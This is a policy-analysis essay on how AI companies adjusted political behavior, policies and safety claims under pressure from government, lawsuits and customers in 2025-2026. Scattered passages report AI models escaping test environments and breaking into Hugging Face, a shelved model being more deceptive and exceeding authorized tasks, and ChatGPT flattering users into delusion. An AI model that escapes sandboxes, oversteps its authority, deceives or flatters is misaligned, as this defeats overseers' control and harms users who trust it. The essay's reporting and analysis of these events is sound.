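Meta was more open about wanting to move its models politically. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7 percent for Llama 3.3. Meta attributed the lean to the types of training data available on the internet, so it presented the change as correcting an error. Competition is another possible motive, because Meta compared Llama 4's political lean with that of Grok, which xAI was marketing as an alternative to "woke" chatbots.

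Later that month Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate DEI programs, sued Meta for defamation because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on ideological and political bias. In a joint statement, they said Meta had made great progress on accuracy and bias since their talks began.

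The lawsuit is enough to explain the settlement, even though it came about two weeks after the executive order. But Meta could have corrected the false statement, an ordinary factual error, without taking advice on ideology, so the advisory role suggests that the company also wanted to show conservatives that it was listening. It is unclear what the advice changed in the model. Anthropic's test can't show this because it used a version of Llama 4 released before Starbuck sued.

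xAI changed Grok's behavior and reversed the change within days. After Grok's "white genocide" answers in May 2025, the company had blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and begun publishing its prompts. In early July it added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the instruction, apologized, and blamed a separate code update that had led Grok to imitate extremist posts.

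The July instruction came before the executive order, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had complained publicly about Grok's answers. His views are therefore a better explanation for the instruction than government pressure. xAI removed it after a public scandal, and outsiders could see which line had been added and removed because xAI had started publishing its prompts after an earlier scandal. If Grok's behavior came partly from other code, as xAI said, the published prompt only partly explained it.

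The Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after the "MechaHitler" posts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation treat this as a sign of political favoritism, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received similar contracts that summer, so the award alone is weak evidence of special treatment. It does show that the posts did not stop the government from doing business with xAI.

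### Promises that companies took down

Two changes in early 2025 affected companies' promises but not their models. On February 4, Google rewrote its 2018 AI principles and removed a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI development. They said the company would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

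Google's rivals had already loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI removed its general ban in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies that November. Competition for defense contracts therefore explains Google's decision at least as well as the change of president. Google did not need to retrain a model, but it gave up a specific promise that critics and employees could have held it to.

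Anthropic's deletion was smaller. In July 2023 it had joined other companies in making voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias. By early March 2025 it had removed the commitments from its transparency page. After a watchdog group called the Midas Project noticed, Anthropic said it still stood by them and would add a section to show how its work matched them. It had not announced the removal or given a political reason for it. The company may have wanted some distance from the previous administration, or it may have been tidying its website, but either way it lost little by removing the text.

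Both cases are more like companies withdrawing environmental claims from their advertising than like a developer dropping a safeguard. But neither company appears to have removed claims to make its advertising match its product, which is the motive a deception-based rule would create.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic refused to give in to the strongest pressure in the record. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Trump's order.

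Anthropic had a lot to lose because Claude was the only frontier model in the Defense Department's classified systems, according to the Nextgov opinion article *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026). The article describes the administration's case as resting on a testable claim that political bias affected Claude's performance. Anthropic's own test offers little support for that claim, since Claude scored within two percentage points of Grok on even-handedness. But a company's test of its own product can't settle the matter. The contract dispute was also about what the military could do with Claude rather than how Claude discussed politics.

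Disclosure could not have resolved this dispute, because the Pentagon already knew about the limits and wanted them removed. Anthropic could only drop them or risk losing the business. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that in March the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, proposed a clause requiring AI providers to allow "any lawful Government purpose". The same draft contained the neutrality principles. The GSA was still taking comments on a retitled version in August, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026). If the "lawful purpose" condition survives, other vendors could face the same choice, and disclosing a restriction would not be enough to keep it.

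In June the government temporarily barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Public Knowledge and its co-authors treat the ban as part of the administration's feud with Anthropic, while the State Attorneys General cite it as a response to the models' ability to find security vulnerabilities. Under the first account, the government was punishing Anthropic for keeping restrictions, whereas under the second it wanted powerful models restricted more tightly. Both motives could have contributed.

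Anthropic's refusal does not show how the company would respond to a deception rule. The limits were contract terms it had chosen to defend in public, and safety is central to its reputation. A developer might drop a little-known adjustment to a hiring tool under much less pressure.

### Refusal rates before and after

If political pressure had led companies to drop constraints, refusals should have become less common. Nobody appears to have published a proper test of this, which would require asking one company's models from before and after the executive order the same political questions, using the same system prompt.

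Meta's figures for Llama come closest, but both models predate the order. Refusal rates also depend on the test. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of Meta's questions, while Anthropic later recorded 9 percent for a version of Llama 4, the highest rate of the models it tested. Anthropic's test included requests to write persuasive essays and jokes, which a model may decline more often than a question. Comparing the two figures would suggest that refusals rose more than fourfold, even though the model family was the same.

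Anthropic's figures of 5 percent for Opus 4.1 and 3 percent for Sonnet 4.5 cannot show what changed after the order, because the company released both models after it. Anthropic tested both with the same system prompt, so the difference reflects how it trained them and perhaps some chance variation.

OpenAI compared older and newer models on the same questions, and GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o and o3 on all five measures, including political refusals. But GPT-5 came out only two weeks after the order, so OpenAI must have finished most of its training before the order was issued. The refusal measure also counts only refusals that lack a valid justification under the Model Spec, so a score could improve because the model answers more questions or because OpenAI adds justifications to the Spec.

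System cards often report how models handle harmful and harmless requests, but developers change the questions and grading methods between releases. A lower refusal rate may also mean that a model has become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, not that its developer dropped a safeguard. A researcher would need to know whether the model still refused the dangerous requests to tell the difference. Anthropic released its political test for anyone to use, so outsiders could run it on older models that remain available. The test would not cover self-harm, medicine or hiring, where the FTC's theory matters more for safety tuning.

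### Since the FTC proposal

As of early December 2026, no company or reporter appears to have linked a model change to the FTC proposal. The most prominent policy change since July is OpenAI's October 29 revision of the Model Spec, which reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to what people intend (the foundation), minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also adjusted some default behaviors and retired much of its detailed style guidance.

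OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that smarter models take more consequential actions and need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. That reason is enough to explain the revision. A company worried about deception claims might also emphasize honesty, as the revision does, but OpenAI had valued honesty in its models long before the proposal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, which is hard to reconcile with a retreat from safety tuning.

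The revision did not immediately change the models either. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not fully follow the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Under a deception-based rule, a company that published such a policy without this caveat could be promising behavior its product lacked, so admitting the gap made the policy safer for OpenAI to publish.

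Companies do not seem to have withdrawn their safety claims quickly. Three weeks after the FTC released its proposal, the State Attorneys General found public statements about safety or restricted content on the websites of OpenAI, xAI and Google, though they took no position on whether the statements were accurate. One was Google's guideline that Gemini should not generate child sexual abuse material, which the FTC's exemptions would cover anyway. Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology blocks in August, but it attributed the change to a more precise classifier.

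The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the proposal has had no effect. Five months is a short time to retrain and release a model, and the draft is not final. A company that dropped a safeguard to avoid the FTC's attention would also have little reason to announce it.

### The most common response

The table separates what each company changed. "None known" means that no public evidence of a change has emerged.

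| Company and date | Model behavior | Published policy | Public claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Followed the Spec better; effect on political answers unclear | More open to controversial topics | Promoted "intellectual freedom" |
| Google, February 2025 | None known | Removed its list of banned applications | Gave up its weapons pledge |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | None known | None known | Removed Biden-era commitments, then reaffirmed them |
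| Meta, April to August 2025 | Fewer political refusals by its own count | None known | Promised less political bias |
| xAI, July 2025 | Loosened, then restored | Published the changed prompts | Apologized |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Lower bias scores for GPT-5 | Published its test | Promised objectivity |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | New instructions on even-handedness | Published the instructions and its test | Promised even-handedness |
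| Anthropic, 2026 | Kept its limits | Kept its limits | Defended them publicly |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Not yet fully in line with the new Spec | Reorganized around five values | Presented the update as alignment work |

Companies most often changed how their models handle political topics and publicized the change. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all did this in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic also published detailed tests or instructions. Google and Anthropic each removed a public commitment. None of the nine entries is a clear case of a company dropping a safeguard against physical harm, such as a refusal to help with weapons or a self-harm rule, and none is a clear case of relabeling. The closest to a dropped safeguard is xAI's July instruction, which loosened a restraint on offensive claims and lasted only days.

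The pattern fits the view that developers give up the safeguards they can drop with little legal or commercial risk. Changing how a chatbot discusses abortion or immigration is unlikely to bring costly lawsuits and may please customers, while dropping a rule about suicide could cost a great deal. But politicians mostly complained about political bias, so companies had no comparable political reason to change their other safeguards.

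The record provides much weaker evidence of why companies made these changes. Several changes came before the executive order, and the same companies were competing for users, seeking defense contracts, answering complaints about needless refusals and learning to train models better. The companies rarely mentioned politics when explaining the changes, and reporters often inferred a political motive from timing alone. The Pentagon dispute is the only case in which the government made a specific demand of a company and the company answered publicly, and that company refused. It would help to compare these companies with developers that sell nothing to the US government. If those developers made the same changes at the same time, federal purchasing power could not be the main reason.

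## What makes dropping safeguards costly

The constraints that companies loosened under political pressure were mostly ones they could drop with few consequences. Dropping a safeguard against death or serious injury can lead to prosecution, lawsuits from bereaved families or lost customers. These risks raise h, the cost of dropping a safeguard in the earlier comparison, much more for some safeguards than for others.

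### Promising a safeguard and removing it

The deception test applies to a missing safeguard as well as a hidden one. A developer that advertises protection for teenagers and then removes it has misled parents. Data security is the closest precedent, because buyers cannot inspect that protection either. Messieh (2024), in *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*, counted 47 FTC actions over unfair or deceptive security practices.

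States have begun to use their own deception laws this way against chatbot companies. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of assuring families that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while knowing of its dangers. It opens with OpenAI's phrase "Built with safety in mind" and the reply "Not so" (News From The States). The suit includes four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance (Quartz, 2026). A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

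Later that month Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Stan (2026) reported the request under the headline "Stop calling it safe". OpenAI could stop calling ChatGPT safe by editing its website, but it would have to change the product to add guardrails.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The allegations may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual chats. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix,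 2026) notes that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits are not eight independent findings.

A developer can avoid this kind of liability by withdrawing the promise before it removes the safeguard, so deception law protects a safeguard only while the company wants to advertise it. Public commitments make withdrawal more awkward. In late September, leading AI companies signed a White House pledge to police their own development. Zweifel-Keegan argued in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC could enforce such commitments. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agreed rules resemble what the companies were already doing. The pledge may therefore have added few safeguards, but it gave the companies another reason not to drop the ones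 they had.

### What the FTC is investigating

The FTC began investigating AI companies over consumer protection in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker reported that the investigation began before July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The FTC must therefore have opened the investigation around the time it published its proposal on hidden steering.

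On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but gave no details (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

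The FTC has not published the demands, but the reporting suggests that it is mainly looking for missing or failed safeguards. A spokesperson said the inquiry concerns potential safety risks from the companies' products. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that it reportedly focuses on controls over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. Investigators could use the requested marketing materials to compare the companies' safeguards with their promises. None of these reports mentions ideological bias or suppressed accuracy.

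Still, the same documents that a company produces in a case about weak safeguards could also expose hidden safeguards and support a case over the failure to disclose them.

Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning is not a forecast. Curi does not say how the design might change, but given what the FTC has asked about, tighter controls on agents seem more likely than the removal of safeguards.

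Ferguson's own position has changed. In 2024 he objected to penalizing Rytr over its customers' possible misuse of its writing tool. On September 25, 2026, he argued that companies are responsible for what their agents do, because nobody would blame a tool for following an instruction. He has also echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, Curi reported. By October, a developer had much less reason to think his FTC cared only about hidden political bias. If the agency might pursue both missing and hidden safeguards, a developer's safest choice is to have safeguards and disclose them.

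### Suits over deaths and injuries

Injured users and their families can sue even if the developer promised nothing. In a negligence case, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In a product liability case, they can argue that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. A clear notice may help the developer rebut the argument about warnings, but it does not make a dangerous design safe.

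The first prominent case was against Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury ruled on their claims.

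In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed his plans with him and discouraged him from letting others see his distress. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

The parents later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its written rules on suicide in 2024 and again in 2025, so that ChatGPT would continue conversations it was previously supposed to refuse. If a jury accepts this, the older rule is evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger and had a way to reduce it. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. That rule does not protect a company that weakened a safeguard before the injury.

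The suits now cover several kinds of safeguard:

- **Self-harm.** Relatives of Joshua Enneking and Zane Shamblin, who both died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI that November. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, filed three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design.
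- **Violence.** The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued in May 2026. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman how his handgun worked and when the student union was busy.
- **Medical advice.** The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They argue that it was in effect practicing medicine without a license.

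None of the suits against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in San Francisco who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. Causation will be difficult to prove, because a person in crisis usually has other troubles and a gunman makes his own decision. But plaintiffs have an unusual advantage because the service often keeps a transcript, which lets a jury read exactly what the chatbot told a person who then died.

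In the earlier cost comparison, the developer dropped its medical caution once a notice became expensive. If it expected even one lawsuit like the epilepsy case, it would estimate a higher cost for dropping that caution. Such a lawsuit gives the developer more reason to stop its chatbot from writing medication schedules than to restore a sentence saying it isn't a doctor.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). The suits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company had other problems. Google had hired away its founders in 2024, it had stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters in late 2025, and it competed with much larger chatbots. In December it announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million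 for its platform, subject to court approval.

Whatever caused the bankruptcy, it shows that lawsuits deter a company less when it can't pay for all the harm it causes. If a company with $30 million in assets causes $300 million of harm, most of the loss falls on its victims. A small developer close to failure therefore has less to fear from dropping a safeguard than OpenAI does.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram in a settlement with nearly every state. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI is making a similar appeal, Fortune reported. This makes commercial sense, because a company that must keep an expensive safeguard loses fewer customers if its rivals must keep one too.

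### Laws that require safeguards

Some laws require a safeguard directly, so a developer can't avoid the requirement by changing its advertising. The most important of these laws for chatbots and AI models are recent.

| Law | What it requires | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion chatbot law | A protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services | November 2025 |
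| California SB 243 | A published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content on companion chatbots | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties for the largest developers | January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Disclosures and consumer rights for automated decisions | January 2027 |
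| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, hiring and credit tools | Risk management, data checks and human oversight | Originally August 2026 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the last of these until as late as December 2027, so it is a less dependable reason to keep a bias correction. American coverage is also patchy. More than half of the states have enacted some kind of AI law, according to EPIC, but most bills concern narrow uses and more than 80 percent of them fail to pass.

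California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have a suicide protocol and publish its details, so they can't legally drop the protocol to avoid disclosing it. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The FTC's argument that a state is forcing companies to deceive their customers doesn't apply to this law, because the state requires them to publish the protocol.

Companies may dispute whether SB 243 covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because the law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. An operator that obeys the California law could still face a federal complaint, because a page on its website might not be as prominent a notice as the FTC wants. The operator could fix that by making the notice more prominent, but dropping the protocol would break state law.

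SB 53 gives less protection. It lets a developer choose many of its own safeguards and later weaken or drop those described in its plan, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law covers catastrophes such as a weapon killing more than 50 people, so it would not stop a developer from making its model less cautious about medical questions.

### Civil rights duties for hiring and lending tools

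Older laws apply to tools that screen job applicants and borrowers. The State Attorneys General cite iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023 after its software automatically rejected older applicants, and a student lender that settled with Massachusetts over its screening technology. Vendors may be liable as well as their customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a case against a maker of hiring software proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

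These duties weaken the FTC's case against bias correction. The attorneys general argue that most consumers expect products to comply with the law. If so, a correction that the law requires would not surprise users. EPIC goes further and argues that a company is more likely to violate Section 5 by breaking civil rights law than by obeying it. It cites the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The agency alleged that the company failed to test whether its facial recognition system was accurate, and that this particularly harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers. However, the FTC brought that case under its previous leadership, and the current Commission may not want to bring a similar one.

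Civil rights law forbids some corrections. Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, so a vendor that added points for one group could create a violation. Retraining the tool on better evidence of who does the job well would be safer. The iTutorGroup case involved software that rejected people because of their age, which is easier to prove than a subtle imbalance in rankings. And in April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, which challenge neutral practices that put one group at a disadvantage. Applicants can still bring such cases under Title VII, but they first have to suspect that software rejected them unfairly.

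### Customers and internal standards

Some customers want safeguards because a failure would harm them. A business that lets an AI agent into its email and financial systems could lose money or data if the agent exceeds its instructions. Hengesbaugh's *AI agents raise new cybersecurity and liability questions* highlights advice that companies should treat such agents as privileged users and build in security controls. This advice fits buyers' interests, but it isn't evidence of what they buy.

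Other customers want fewer restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models after clashing with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. The Pentagon may have wanted a second supplier anyway, but the move shows that a developer can lose a major customer over a safeguard. Commercial pressure therefore gives developers more reason to keep controls that make an agent obey its buyer than to keep limits on what the buyer may do.

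A developer's own standards can also be expensive to uphold. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety tests, according to Walker. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

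OpenAI gave up at least a month of sales from a new model because it considered the model unsafe to release. But it also had strong outside reasons to wait. Its models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, the FTC investigation was already under way, and Florida asked for its injunction on the same day. A public interest law group sued over the break-in the next day. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these mattered. The decision also concerned a model that might deceive its users or exceed its authority, so it does not show that OpenAI would delay a release because a model flattered people slightly more than the last one.

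### Harms too small to sue over

The pressures described so far are strongest when a safeguard's failure has an identifiable victim. The ratings below are rough judgments, and a new law or a large verdict could change them.

| Safeguard | Who might sue | Is there a legal duty to keep it? | Do customers support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with attacks | Victims' families and states | Partly, through developers' risk plans | Broadly |
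| Protecting users in crisis | Families and states | Yes, for companion chatbots in two large states | Many do, but some resent it |
| Keeping agents within their instructions | Companies that agents damage | Partly | Yes, especially businesses |
| Medical caution | Injured patients | Very little | Divided |
| Correcting subtle bias in hiring | Rejected applicants, if they find out | Yes, but it is hard to enforce | Some employers |
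| Resisting flattery | People with severe delusions | Very little | Weakly, unless the flattery is obvious |

Suppose that each year, a limit on flattery saves 10 million users from a $1 mistake each, while another safeguard prevents one death for which the developer would have to pay $10 million. Measured in money, both prevent the same loss. But users wouldn't sue over $1, so only the second safeguard saves the developer money. Users could try to combine their claims in a class action, but their conversations would all differ, and each user might have made the same mistake without the flattery. A state could sue on their behalf, but it would need to know that the limit had existed or that flattery had increased.

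By this reasoning, developers would readily drop limits on flattery. The best-known case only partly fits this prediction. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users quickly complained that it praised even terrible ideas. Public ridicule was enough to make the company start withdrawing the update within days, even though users had no deception rule or court order to rely on.

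But by OpenAI's account, the flattery got through after the company added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, users in small-scale trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. In effect, the company had weakened a safeguard by accident, and the user trials had encouraged it to continue. Users objected because the change was sudden and easy to mock in screenshots. If OpenAI had made the same change gradually over a year, they might never have noticed.

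Users also protested in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5. Many said they had lost a warmer companion, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. These users may have missed its style or familiar habits more than its praise. Still, the two protests suggest that customers will punish absurd flattery but may pay for a milder kind.

In extreme cases, flattery can also lead a user to sue. According to the Florida Attorney General, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks over several weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the chat logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86 percent of their communications and flattered him in 91 percent. Brooks has sued OpenAI. Florida pleads flattery as a harm in itself, alleging that it keeps users talking and sells subscriptions. The state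 also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That figure is weak evidence of flattery, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions and people had chosen to share those conversations.

Such lawsuits give OpenAI a reason to detect delusions in long conversations, where the worst injuries occur, but much less reason to make ChatGPT more candid about an ordinary business plan or a mediocre poem.

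The FTC's theory mostly doesn't cover flattery, so developers have no new legal reason to stop trying to prevent it. Subtle bias correction is more vulnerable, because the FTC has singled it out and the people it protects rarely know it exists. A vendor could drop it without anyone complaining, unless an employer asks for it or a rejected applicant manages to sue.
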